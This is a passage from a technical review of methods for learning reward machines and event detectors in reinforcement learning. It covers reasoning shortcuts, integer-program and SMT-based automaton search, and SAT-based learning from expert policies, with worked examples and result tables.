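where $D$ contains the combinations of true concepts that occur in the data and $C$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. With the rule fixed at $\beta^*$, the formula reduces to the count of ordinary reasoning shortcuts, not including the correct map.

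They estimated both counts for the parity task with fewer digits and every pair in the data:

| Digits in use | Wrong extractors, rule fixed | Wrong pairs, rule learned | Wrong pairs, ignoring unused parts of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.45 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.39 × 10²⁰ | 4,210,000 |

Their text describes the first row as the digits 0 to 4, but a hand count matches that row only if the digits are 0 to 3. The same count explains the figure of about 111,000. An extractor cannot give an even and an odd digit the same symbol, so 12 extractors use two symbols, 48 use three and 24 use all four. The rule is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of symbols. An extractor with two symbols uses only four entries, so the other 12 can hold anything, which gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ rules for each such extractor. The total is $12 \times 4{,}096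 + 48 \times 128 + 24 = 55{,}320$, and allowing the model to swap the two digits doubles it to 110,640.

Nearly all of the very large counts therefore come from rules for symbols that the extractor never outputs. The last column leaves these out, which makes it the fairer comparison. Learning the rule roughly doubles the number of wrong solutions with four digits and multiplies it by 16 with eight. The unused entries amount to spare symbols, and deleting the symbols that the detector never produces would remove them from an automaton.

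By the same hand count, every wrong pair that remains for four digits merges digits of the same parity, and none would mispredict a label on this task.

### When only the intended pair is left

Checking deterministic pairs is enough under three conditions, which Bortolotti and colleagues combine in their main theorem:

- the input always determines the true concepts;
- the true concepts always determine the label;
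- the inference layer never gains by splitting probability between two concepts that lead to different labels, a property they call extremality.

If these conditions hold and the count above is zero, every model that maximizes the likelihood has the intended semantics, including models that assign probabilities to concepts. Layers based on probabilistic logic satisfy extremality because they average the labels of the individual concepts. A linear layer may not satisfy it unless its weights make it almost deterministic.

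The theorem doesn't cover the fully learnable reward machine, but a short argument gives a similar result. The probability the model assigns to a reward is the probability that a random run, with a random symbol and a random transition at each step, produces that reward. If the model always assigns probability 1 to the correct reward, every run with positive probability must produce the correct reward. Picking one possible symbol for each observation, and one possible next state for each row of each transition matrix, therefore gives an ordinary detector and automaton that are also perfect. So every perfect probabilistic solution is a mixture of perfect deterministic ones. Probabilities can still add imperfect solutions that are good enough for a policy, such as the soft two-state machine that counts visits.

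Training is imperfect in practice, so a model can predict labels well and still get the symbols and rule wrong, even on a task with no shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues used the sum of two digits as such a task, with each digit processed separately. One of their models was a concept bottleneck network with a simple inference layer, and they report its F1 scores averaged over five runs. When trained with a small extra loss term that favours spreading the predictions over all the symbols, it scored 0.98 on the labels, 0.99 on the digits and 1.00 on the rule. Without that term, the label score was still 0.98, but the digit score fell to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37.

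### Measuring the shortcuts

The table compares F1 scores on the sum and parity tasks. Since the learned concepts have no names, Bortolotti and colleagues matched them to the true digits as well as possible before scoring the digits and the rule.

| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: digits | Sum: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: digits | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL (true rule given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
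| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DSL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| DPL* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| bears* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

DSL learns its rule as a lookup table, and DPL* is a version of DSL with probabilistic logic. SENN is a network that also has to reconstruct its input, and bears* combines several extractors.

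On the parity task, label scores are nearly perfect, but digit scores are poor and rule scores are at or below chance. A detector with one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones would match two digits out of ten, for an accuracy of 0.20 and an F1 score of 0.07. DSL scored exactly that on both measures, and DPL* came within 0.02. Both apparently found the two-symbol alphabet expected with complete data. Bortolotti and colleagues call this simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on simpler concepts and rules than the true ones. In a test with rendered scenes of two to four objects, three models had label scores of 0.99 and concept scores of 0.25 or less. Two of the three learned their rule, and in both the rule scored 0.01.

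They then trained the concept bottleneck network on the parity task without any (even, odd) pairs and tried two kinds of help, which were labels for the individual digits and examples of the true rule:

| Digit labels | Rule examples | Labels, familiar kinds of pair | Labels, (even, odd) pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
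| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, so the network had learned a definite rule that is wrong for this order, as the subtraction shortcut would be. Labelling every digit did not prevent this, because the rule can be wrong even when the detector is correct. Even with both kinds of help, the rule by itself scored 0.69 on the missing pairs, with large differences between runs.

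Bortolotti and colleagues also tested methods that need no labels. Reconstruction makes the model rebuild the input from its concepts, entropy maximisation spreads the predictions over all the concepts, and contrastive learning gives altered copies of an image the same concepts. On the parity task, none of them improved the digits or the rule, even in combination. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging digits, but the additional symbols still didn't match the real ones. Parity labels don't distinguish one odd digit from another, so we should expect the model to fail to recover ten digits. The missing-order experiment is stronger evidence that joint learning goes wrong in ways that matter.

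### From single inputs to episodes

A classifier of this kind maps one input to one label, whereas a reward machine reads a sequence. If we treat an episode of fixed length $T$ as one input, the symbol at each step as a concept, and the list of rewards as the label, the theorem applies with one change. Reordering the concepts counts as harmless in a classifier, but an episode has a fixed order, and a detector that processes one observation at a time cannot reorder the steps.

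The counts do not carry over directly to automata, because the theorem allows any table from symbol sequences to rewards. For five symbols and 30 steps, such a table has about $10^{21}$ rows. A five-state automaton has only 25 transitions and reuses them at every step, so once an episode determines a transition, it is known for all later episodes. Every automaton corresponds to some table, so a count of zero for tables still guarantees a unique solution for automata, but a large count doesn't show that automata are equally ambiguous.

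The condition on the data is harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning than in classification, where someone chooses the training set and can add the missing pairs. In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy and the layout of the environment determine which sequences occur, and each observation constrains the next. Marconato and colleagues list as an open question how to use this dependence to detect shortcuts.

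The remedies also change what the symbols mean. Digit labels amount to labelled observations, which joint learning was meant to make unnecessary. Reconstruction and contrastive learning separate observations that look different, so they could distinguish the pit from the lava, but they would be just as likely to distinguish two empty cells with different backgrounds. The rewards don't determine which of these differences a person would want to keep.

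The theory also assumes that the learned and true concepts share the same set of possible values. A learner that isn't given the vocabulary usually has too many symbols or too few. Marconato and colleagues call this case unexplored and expect it to have more shortcuts. For complete sequences of rewards, the column test handles both problems, since surplus symbols merge and too few symbols leave rewards that no automaton can predict. No comparable result exists for the partial records that agents produce.

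## Finding hidden triggers by exact search over reward conflicts

With complete data, a learner could treat each raw observation as an input letter and derive the symbols from the smallest automaton. In a small discrete world, it can try this with whatever episodes it has. A solver searches for the smallest automaton that accounts for the rewards in the recorded steps, and the steps that change the automaton's state serve as the events. Hyde and Santos formulated this search as an integer program in 2024, improving on two earlier methods that learned automata from raw histories.

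### Automata over raw histories

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019), the automaton reads the environment's states and the agent's actions directly, so it needs no event detector. It accepts any history that ends in a reward. The agent adds the automaton's state to its observation and learns a policy on the pair.

Two algorithms were tried for learning the automaton, L* and EDSM. In L*, the agent acts as the teacher. It checks whether a history earns the reward by trying to reproduce that history in the environment, and it checks a proposed automaton by looking for an episode that contradicts it. EDSM learns from a fixed set of examples. It builds a tree with a branch for every recorded history, then merges states as long as no merged state mixes rewarded and unrewarded histories.

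Gaon and Brafman prove that the L* version converges to an optimal policy in the limit, because the agent will eventually reproduce any possible history by chance. Their implementation stopped trying to reproduce a history after a fixed number of attempts and recorded it as unrewarded, which the proof doesn't cover.

L* worked well when the agent could produce any sequence at will, as in a task that rewarded playing one arm of a gambling machine four times in a row and then another arm. It made little progress in a 5×5 robot world that rewarded picking up fruit after cleaning two stains. Moves in that world did not go as intended 40% of the time, so the agent could rarely reproduce the history it needed, and the automaton grew large and overfitted the map.

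EDSM did better on that reward, but only after Gaon and Brafman shortened the episodes, kept at most 1,000 unrewarded ones, and rejected any automaton with more than 20 states. In one test, the agent with a learned automaton beat the agent with the correct one. They explain that the learned automata partly encoded where the objects lay on that map, which helped the policy but was irrelevant to the task.

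In *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023), Christoffersen, Li and colleagues replaced both algorithms with a method from *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (2020). That method writes the search for an automaton as an integer program and penalises extra transitions, so a few misleading histories don't make the automaton larger. On four small tasks, including a noisy 5×5 grid that withheld the reward in 10% of successful episodes, their agent needed fewer environment steps than a recurrent network trained with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm. Hyde and Santos object that the comparison favours the automaton, because Q-learning on a handful of states fills in a table directly, while a network has to approximate the same values from large batches of data.

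One of the four tasks was a hallway of ten cells in which the agent had to reach the right end and then the left end. Two runs of the method produced different automata. Both gave the agent enough memory for an optimal policy, but one misclassified some histories, so an agent can act optimally with an automaton that is wrong about the reward.

If an automaton can only accept or reject, a task with several reward values also needs a separate automaton for each value, and the learner can't use an early reward as a clue to a later one. Hyde and Santos avoid both problems by learning a reward machine.

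### Reward conflicts

Hyde and Santos call two steps a reward conflict if they have the same state, action and next state but different rewards. If rewards are deterministic, a conflict proves that the reward depends on something missing from the current state. Their method assigns a machine state to every point in every stored episode so that conflicting steps no longer look the same.

To set up the program, choose a number of machine states $K$. For step $n$ of episode $m$, and for every pair of machine states $i$ and $j$, the program has a variable $O_{m,n,i,j}$. It equals 1 if the machine moves from $i$ to $j$ at that step and 0 otherwise. A solution must obey these rules:

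- Each step has exactly one pair of machine states.
- Every episode starts in machine state 1.
- Each step starts in the machine state where the previous step ended.
- The same transition from the same machine state always leads to the same next machine state.
- The same transition between the same two machine states always pays the same reward.

Many solutions can satisfy these rules, so Hyde and Santos look for the simplest. Let $I_{s,a,s',i,j}$ equal 1 if the machine moves from $i$ to $j$ on any recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$. The solver minimises

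$$z = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{\substack{j=1 \\ j \neq i}}^{K} I_{s,a,s',i,j}$$

where the outer sum runs over the distinct transitions in the stored episodes. The total $z$ is the number of hidden triggers, meaning transitions that change the machine state. The search starts with $K = 2$ and adds a state only if no solution exists, so it minimises the number of states before the number of triggers.

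The program grows quickly, needing $40 \times 100 \times 4^2 = 64{,}000$ variables for 40 episodes of 100 steps with four machine states. In their experiments, Hyde and Santos assume that the machine never returns to a state it has left, which leaves only the pairs with $j \geq i$ and reduces the count to 40,000.

The assumption is harmless for tasks that only move forward. For an endless patrol of four rooms, however, the machine needs four new states for every lap. Hyde and Santos argue that this is not a limitation, because the stored episodes are finite and a long enough chain of states can reproduce them. But such a chain makes no predictions beyond its last lap. Shehab and colleagues' method, which searches for a machine that fits an expert's choices instead of rewards, can learn the cycle itself.

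### Entering or leaving the coffee tile

Suppose an agent must fetch coffee before going to the office, and it has recorded two episodes. In one, it walks from the hall to the office and receives a reward of 0. In the other, it walks from the hall to the coffee tile, back to the hall, and then to the office, and receives a reward of 1. The same move from the hall to the office gave different rewards, so one machine state isn't enough.

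Two states are enough, and two solutions have the minimum of one trigger:

| Episode | Step | Reward | Trigger on entering the coffee tile | Trigger on leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall to office | 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | hall to coffee | 0 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | coffee to hall | 0 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| 2 | hall to office | 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

In both solutions, the machine is in state 1 for the unrewarded move to the office and in state 2 for the rewarded one. They have the same objective value, so the solver can return either. They are also equally good for the policy, because the agent can tell from its position when it is on the coffee tile. If the only way from the coffee to the office is through the hall, no further episode on this map can distinguish them.

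With more routes, the objective does favor one trigger, but only because of the paths the agent happened to take. If the agent has reached the coffee tile from two sides and always left it by the same side, a trigger on entering counts twice and a trigger on leaving counts once, so the solver picks leaving. With one way in and two ways out, it picks entering.

In their experiments, Hyde and Santos used a narrower version in which a trigger depends only on the cell the agent enters. Entering the coffee tile is then the same trigger from any direction, and "leaving the coffee" becomes "entering the hall". If, in another episode, the agent walks from the hall to a desk, back to the hall and on to the office, and receives a reward of 0, then entering the hall can't be what changes the reward.

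### Searching and exploring in turns

A solution covers only the stored episodes, so Hyde and Santos pair the solver with a Q-learning agent that collects new ones. The agent starts with a single machine state, which amounts to assuming no hidden history. As it plays an episode, it tracks its position and the machine state and compares each reward with the machine's prediction.

If the rewards agree, the agent updates its Q-values as usual. If they conflict, the system stores the episode and reruns the solver on all stored episodes. It then resets the Q-values to 0, because the machine states may now mean something else. Episodes without a conflict never enter the program, which keeps it small.

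Hyde and Santos treat each machine as a hypothesis that the agent tests by pursuing reward. Early machines were often based on the wrong pattern, and the agent's reward varied a lot over the first 20,000 episodes. A bad machine tends to make the agent expect a reward that doesn't come, which produces the next conflict.

They also support the mapping with a theorem that it preserves the total reward of every stored episode, with each reward weighted by the probability of its transition. The proof uses only the rule that each step has exactly one pair of machine states, so the theorem would also hold for a machine with the wrong triggers. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

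### Four office tasks

The main test was the office grid from the early work on reward machines. Hyde and Santos hid the true machine, its symbols and its detector from the agent, which saw only its position. They ran each task ten times for 100,000 episodes. Stepping on a plant ended the episode, and they added a penalty of 1 for it.

| Task | States in the true machine | Average states found | Stored episodes | Total solving time |
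|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 s |
| Mail to the office | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 s |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 4 | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 s |
| Patrol four rooms in order | 4 | 4 | 44 | 12,000 s |

The agent learned to perform optimally on all four tasks. The learner needed very few stored episodes, but solving time grew far faster than the number of episodes. From the coffee task to the patrol task, the number of states doubled, stored episodes rose elevenfold, and total time rose from a tenth of a second to more than three hours on a 32-core machine.

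The learner can miss part of a task, as in coffee-and-mail. The agent may fetch the items in either order, and representing both orders takes four states. An agent that always fetches the coffee first never produces the conflict that would reveal the other order. Hyde and Santos report that the agent occasionally settled on one order and then needed fewer states. This may have happened more often than "occasionally" suggests. The average was 3.2 states, so if every run ended with three or four, about eight of the ten runs missed one of the orders.

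A similar problem almost made the coffee task useless as a test. The shortest route to the office crossed the coffee tile, so even an agent with no memory earned the full reward and encountered no conflict. Hyde and Santos raised the rate of random actions from 10% to 20% until the first conflict appeared.

They also gave the finished machine states to a deep Q-network, which learns Q-values with a neural network instead of a table, and compared it with recurrent networks that had to learn their own memory. The deep Q-network learned at least as fast on every task, with the largest lead on the patrol. This answers their objection to the earlier comparison, since both sides now used networks. However, the deep Q-network started training after the search was over, so its learning curves don't include the hours that the solver spent on the patrol.

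### Rewards along the way

The office tasks give a reward only at the end. To measure how much intermediate rewards help, Hyde and Santos built a small kitchen world in which an agent cooks, eats and leaves. Cooking has a penalty of 0.1 the first time and 0.3 the second, to represent boredom. Eating then gives a reward of 2 for a well-cooked meal and 1 for an undercooked one. A harder version adds washing up, which has a smaller penalty after cooking once than after cooking twice.

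They compared each task with a version that pays the same total in one sum when the agent leaves. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Task | Rewards | Stored episodes | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, eat, leave | along the way | 6.2 | 4.4 s |
| | only on leaving | 22.4 | 1,102.9 s |
| Cook, eat, wash, leave | along the way | 10.8 | 153.8 s |
| | only on leaving | – | no stable solution in 100,000 s |

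When the penalty for cooking is 0.1 and then 0.3, the conflict appears right next to its cause, and resolving it forces the machine to change state when the agent first cooks. That change also helps to explain the later difference between the two meals. If every reward comes when the agent leaves, the solver has to consider every earlier step or combination of steps as a possible cause. The times varied widely between runs (the 1,102.9-second figure had a standard deviation of 1,068.8 seconds), but that variation is too small to explain a factor of 250.

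Hyde and Santos treat the lump-sum version as a stand-in for learning separate accept-or-reject automata, which can't use earlier rewards as clues. They didn't run such a learner, so the test measures the value of intermediate rewards more directly than the value of reward machines. Sparse rewards also hampered the neural reward machine.

### Where the exact search breaks down

Because a conflict requires two identical steps, the method is limited to discrete states and actions and can't generalise. If the coffee area covers three cells, the learner has to discover a trigger for each of them separately. The solver has no rule for a transition that is missing from the stored episodes.

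Hyde and Santos's program also needs deterministic rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a mining task with noisy rewards, where the closest ordinary reward machine assigns exactly 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. If two deliveries of gold earned slightly different rewards, the program would treat them as a conflict and invent a trigger to explain the noise. Hyde and Santos suggest comparing the distributions of rewards after different histories, but haven't tested this. Christoffersen and colleagues' program tolerates some noise because it doesn't have to fit every history.

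Preferring the fewest states can also fail when the agent doesn't observe everything that affects its moves. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that sees only which room it is in. It must fetch a key to open a locked room, visit the toilet inside, and then sit on a sofa in a third room. The smallest reward machine has two states, because the reward depends only on whether the agent has been to the toilet. But the policy must also depend on whether the agent has the key, since the door won't open without it.

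Wu and colleagues add a second automaton that predicts the next observation, so its state records the key. They build both automata by merging states directly, and report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over earlier methods, including Hyde and Santos's. However, their method learns only the automata and must be given an event detector.

### Formulas in place of symbols

A learner that described an event as a region instead of a list of steps would need far fewer triggers and could handle continuous states. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) takes this approach. (An earlier formalism by Zhou and Li has the same name, but there the user draws the machine and the algorithm only fills in missing values.) Krug and Neider's machines replace the event detector with guards, which are formulas over the observation. Each transition carries a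 guard, and the machine takes the transition when the observation makes the guard true.

Each guard is a formula in linear real arithmetic. It compares weighted sums of the observation's components with constants, and can join these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the guard "x is at least 5 and below 6, and y is at least 5 and below 6" describes one room in a continuous office world. From each machine state, every possible observation must satisfy guards leading to exactly one next state.

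Each machine state has its own guards, as in Mens and Maler's automata. But Krug and Neider learn the guards from an agent's episodes, without a teacher.

### Learning the guards

Krug and Neider's algorithm, LSRM, works much like Hyde and Santos's loop. The agent starts with a one-state machine and learns a policy with it. When the environment's reward differs from the machine's, LSRM stores the episode as a counterexample, searches for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples, and restarts policy learning. The search uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints.

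The solver decides which transitions exist, which machine state each counterexample is in at each step, and what reward each guard gives. The constraints require each counterexample to start in the initial state, to follow a guard that its observation satisfies at every step, and to produce the recorded rewards. If no machine with a given number of states fits, the search adds a state.

In the simpler setting, the user provides a list of formulas and the solver selects from it. This is close to providing the event detector, because a user who can write the formula for the room already knows where the room is. The solver still has to work out which formulas matter and in what order.

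In the other setting, which comes closer to learning the events, the user provides only a template and the solver fills in the numbers. Krug and Neider use boxes, which set a lower and an upper bound on each component of the observation, and also allow the negation of a box to cover "anywhere else". LSRM defines each guard as its own template being true and all the other templates in that state being false, so that two guards are never true at once. This avoids much slower constraints that range over every possible observation. Any observation that no guard covers gets a self-loop with a reward of 0.

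Suppose the agent, in the same machine state, has received a reward at $x = 5.2$ and $x = 5.8$ but not at 4.6 or 6.3. Any lower bound above 4.6 and up to 5.2 fits, as does any upper bound above 5.8 and up to 6.3. The solver may pick any of them, because LSRM has no objective for ranking boxes. If it picks 4.7 as the lower bound and the agent later earns nothing at 4.9, the episode becomes a counterexample and the bound moves. Unlike Hyde and Santos's triggers, the box also gives a prediction for 5.5, which the agent has never visited.

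Krug and Neider prove that LSRM converges to a machine that gives the same rewards as the true one on every possible episode. The proof assumes that the formulas or templates can express the true guards and that the agent observes every sequence of states infinitely often. In a continuous world with random movement, an exact sequence of positions is unlikely to recur, so the guarantee is of little use there. They claim convergence of the policy only for finite worlds.

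### What the learned machines look like

They tested LSRM in a discrete and a continuous version of the office. In one task, the agent had to visit two inner offices in order and return to the start, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. In the other, it had to run between three corners. A third task used a modified Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Here the car had to climb the right-hand hill, come almost to rest in the valley, and then climb the left-hand hill.

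In the discrete office, both settings of LSRM reached the best possible reward. In the continuous worlds, they learned good but not optimal policies, as did agents given the correct machine from the start. Krug and Neider attribute the shortfall to the deep Q-networks that all of these agents used. They also tested two baselines without a machine: Q-learning in the discrete office and, in the continuous worlds, a deep Q-network given the last 100 observations. Both did worse than the agents with a machine.

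The learned machines are more informative than the scores. The ones Krug and Neider show for the inner-offices task have the right structure. With formulas provided, the learned machine had one state fewer than the original, because the episode ends at the last reward and nothing afterwards matters. With templates in the discrete office, the learned boxes had different edges from the true ones but contained the same cells.

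In the continuous office, the learned machine differed from the true one only in thin strips along the edges of the boxes. For the first room, a unit square starting at (5, 5), the learned bounds were off by at most about 0.002. A person could read the room's location directly from the guard, which none of the neural detectors described so far allows.

Events are easy to find in this task, though, because each of the three rooms has its own reward. The kitchen experiments suggest that a single reward at the end would make the search much harder. Krug and Neider report rewards and learned machines for LSRM, but not solving times.

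The templates also encode a good deal of knowledge about the world. The user sets the number of guards per state and assumes that events are boxes, which suit positions and speeds. But a single box would need 24,576 bounds for the images in Umili and colleagues' grid world.

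## Recovering events and automaton from an expert's choices

The searches by Hyde and Santos and by Krug and Neider both use rewards. An expert's actions can take the place of rewards when nobody has recorded any. A courier with coffee walks towards the office and one without it walks towards the coffee machine, so the direction each takes from the same spot shows how far along the task is. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay's 2026 method learns an event detector and an automaton only from how an expert acts after each possible path through a small grid, without being given rewards, symbols or machine states.

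### The history policy

The expert follows a reward machine with a true detector $L$, and the learner sees neither. At each step, the expert knows its cell $s$ and its machine state $q$, and takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s, q)$. The learner doesn't see $q$. It has the history policy instead, written $\pi_h(a \mid s, \tau)$, which is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in cell $s$ after following the path $\tau$. The two are linked by

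$$\pi_h(a \mid s, \tau) = \pi\big(a \mid s,\, \delta^*(q_0, L(\tau))\big)$$

where $L(\tau)$ is the sequence of symbols along the path and $\delta^*$ gives the machine state after the automaton has read all of them.

The expert chooses its actions partly at random. It maximises the expected discounted reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Because of this bonus, it gives every action some probability and eventually produces every path the grid allows. The history policy therefore covers detours and wrong orders that an expert who always took the best route would never show.

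The key lemma is that if the expert's action probabilities in the same cell differ after two histories, the histories end in different machine states. This follows from the equation above, which gives the same probabilities in a cell for any two histories that end in the same machine state.

One of the test tasks is to patrol four rooms, A, B, C and D, repeatedly in that order. The machine has four states, one for each room the expert may be heading for. After entering A and then B, the expert heads for C. If it then enters C but slips back into B, it heads for D. Even in the same cell of room B, the expert's action probabilities differ between these two cases, so the two histories must end in different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example.

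A negative example resembles Hyde and Santos's reward conflict, but it can appear much sooner after the event that caused it, because an expert changes direction as soon as the event happens, while a reward may come only at the end of the task.

### Constraints with an unknown detector

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true-or-false values that make every condition in a list of logical conditions true. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), an earlier draft of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, had already used one to find the automaton when the detector is given. The unknowns in that draft are variables $b_{ikj}$, each equal to 1 if symbol $k$ moves the machine from state $i$ to state $j$.

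When the detector is unknown too, it needs variables of its own. Let $\ell_{sk}$ equal 1 if the detector gives cell $s$ the symbol $k$. The solver must then satisfy these conditions:

- Each cell has exactly one symbol.
- Each symbol leads from each machine state to exactly one next state.
- The first cell has a fixed symbol, which removes some solutions that differ only in their names.
- The two histories in every negative example end in different machine states.

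The last condition connects the detector to the automaton. If $B_k$ is the matrix of the values $b_{ikj}$ for symbol $k$, then the transition matrix for cell $s$ and the machine state after the path $\tau = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ are

$$T_s = \sum_k \ell_{sk} B_k, \qquad v_\tau = e_1 T_{s_1} T_{s_2} \cdots T_{s_n}$$

where $e_1$ has a 1 for the initial state and 0 elsewhere. A negative example $\{\tau, \tau'\}$ becomes the condition $v_\tau \cdot v_{\tau'} = 0$. These are the neural reward machine's equations with every probability restricted to 0 or 1.

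For the patrol on a 4×4 grid, with four symbols and four machine states, the detector and the automaton have 64 variables each. Before any conditions apply, these variables allow $4^{16} \times 4^{16} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of detector and automaton.

Negative examples only require that certain histories lead to different machine states. A machine with a separate state for every history would satisfy all of them, so the learner needs a cap on the number of states. When the detector is given, Shehab and colleagues start with one state and add more until a solution exists.

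### How long the histories must be

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so it matters whether the learner can ever stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that it can. If $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the cap on machine states, histories longer than

$$l^* = |S|\, u_{\max}^2$$

rule out no further candidates. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

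1. Suppose a candidate detector and automaton satisfy every condition up to length $l^*$ but fail on a longer pair, $\tau$ and $\tau'$. The expert acts differently after the two histories in the same cell, and the candidate puts both in the same machine state.
2. Run the true machine and the candidate side by side along $\tau$. Each step gives a triple of cell, true machine state and candidate machine state. There are at most $l^*$ different triples, so a longer path must repeat one.
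3. Cut out the part of the path between the two occurrences. The agent can still walk what remains, because the cut starts and ends in the same cell, and the path still ends in the same triple. Repeat until the path has at most $l^*$ steps.
4. Shorten $\tau'$ in the same way. The true machine states at the end haven't changed, so the expert still acts differently after the two shortened paths. The candidate still puts both in the same state. It therefore fails on a pair of length $l^*$ or less, which contradicts step 1.

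For the patrol, the bound is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps. In practice, nine steps were enough, or six when the detector was given. The bound is useful mainly as proof that the problem is finite, since nobody could list all the paths of 256 steps.

### What the guarantee covers

A candidate that meets every condition up to length $l^*$ meets them at all lengths. Its machine state and the current cell then determine how the expert acts after any history, so a policy that copies the expert can use the machine state as its memory.

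The theorem does not limit how many such candidates there are, but the true detector and automaton always satisfy the conditions, provided the caps on states and symbols are large enough. If the remaining candidates are all renamings of one another, the learner has found the true pair and can stop, however short the histories are. If other candidates remain at $l^*$, longer histories can't rule them out.

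The solver also returns no rewards. In the 2025 method, a separate step finds them by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Such rewards are never unique. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in an environment if the optimal experts for the two act identically after every history. For example, two machines are policy-equivalent if they differ only in that one gives an extra 1 at every step of an endless task. Policy-equivalent machines can also differ on a transition that the map never allows.

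Waiting until only renamings remain may therefore be stricter than necessary. The 2026 paper suggests stopping once all candidates are policy-equivalent, but leaves the test for policy equivalence to future work.

### Choosing which histories to ask about

Most long histories are useless. A path that loops back to a cell and machine state it has already been in adds nothing, but the learner doesn't know the machine states and so can't discard these paths in advance. The active version of the method looks for histories on which the surviving candidates disagree:

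1. Use every history up to a short length, and collect the candidates that fit.
2. Draw a random sample of these candidates.
3. For each one, search for pairs of histories that are one step longer, end in the same cell, and lead this candidate to the same machine state.
4. Score each pair by how evenly it divides the sample. The score is the number of candidates that put both histories in one state or the number that put them in different states, whichever is smaller.
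5. Look up the expert's action probabilities for the 250 best pairs. If they differ, add the pair as a negative example.
6. Run the solver again. Stop if only renamings remain, and otherwise lengthen the histories by one step and return to step 2.

A pair of histories that divides the candidates evenly removes half of them only if the expert acts differently after the two histories. If the expert acts the same way after both, the pair removes none, because the converse of the lemma doesn't hold.

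This makes the search much less efficient than ordinary halving. For the patrol, histories of up to six steps left 1,152 candidates, or 32 distinct ones if each has 36 renamings. Five yes-or-no questions that each halved the candidates would reduce 32 to 1, but the active method looked up 250 pairs at each additional length, or 1,750 by length 13.

### Two tasks on a 4×4 grid

Both test tasks, pick-and-drop and the patrol, take place on a grid of 16 cells, where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. In pick-and-drop, it travels back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell in opposite corners while avoiding a danger zone of four cells.

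Given every history up to nine steps long, the solver found 12 solutions for pick-and-drop, all renamings of the true one. Each solution gave the pickup, the drop-off and the danger zone separate symbols and all other cells a fourth. For the patrol, the solver found 36 solutions, again all renamings ($3! \times 3!$, because the initial state and the first cell's symbol are fixed). Changing the rooms to irregular shapes like Tetris pieces made no difference.

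For the patrol, Shehab and colleagues compared the cost of the exhaustive and active versions:

| | Exhaustive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find negative examples | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Solver time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
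| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The memory saving is less important than it looks. Shehab and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 negative examples for each final cell, so the solver received at most 80,000 of the 414 million. It still found exactly the right 36 solutions, so nearly all the other examples were redundant.

Total time halved mostly because the solver took less time. In the active version, the solver spent 2,350 of its 2,417 seconds on the starting problem, which used six-step histories. Starting with shorter histories would reduce this time but leave more candidates to sort out. Pick-and-drop, for example, started from three-step histories and had more than 150,000 candidates, of which the experimenters kept 10,000.

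The active version doesn't always finish. The table shows how often it reached the true solution, and the number of candidates it sampled makes a clear difference:

| Task | Candidates sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-drop (15 trials) | 100 | all trials correct by 12 steps |
| | 50 | settled on the true solutions by 18 steps |
| Patrol (30 trials) | 200 | 96.6% correct by 13 steps |
| | 100 | 83.3% correct by 13 steps |

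Choosing pairs at random did far worse. It left an average of 378 candidates on the patrol, and on pick-and-drop it produced no useful constraint even at 20 steps.

In both tasks, the active method needed longer histories than the exhaustive one, which found the answer with histories of nine steps. The active method should have a greater advantage on tasks that need more than ten steps, where the exhaustive one is no longer practical, but neither test used such a task.

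### Differences that don't change behaviour

Two histories form a negative example only if the expert acts differently after one than after the other. An event that has no lasting effect on the expert's behaviour therefore does not affect the constraints, even if the expert cares about it.

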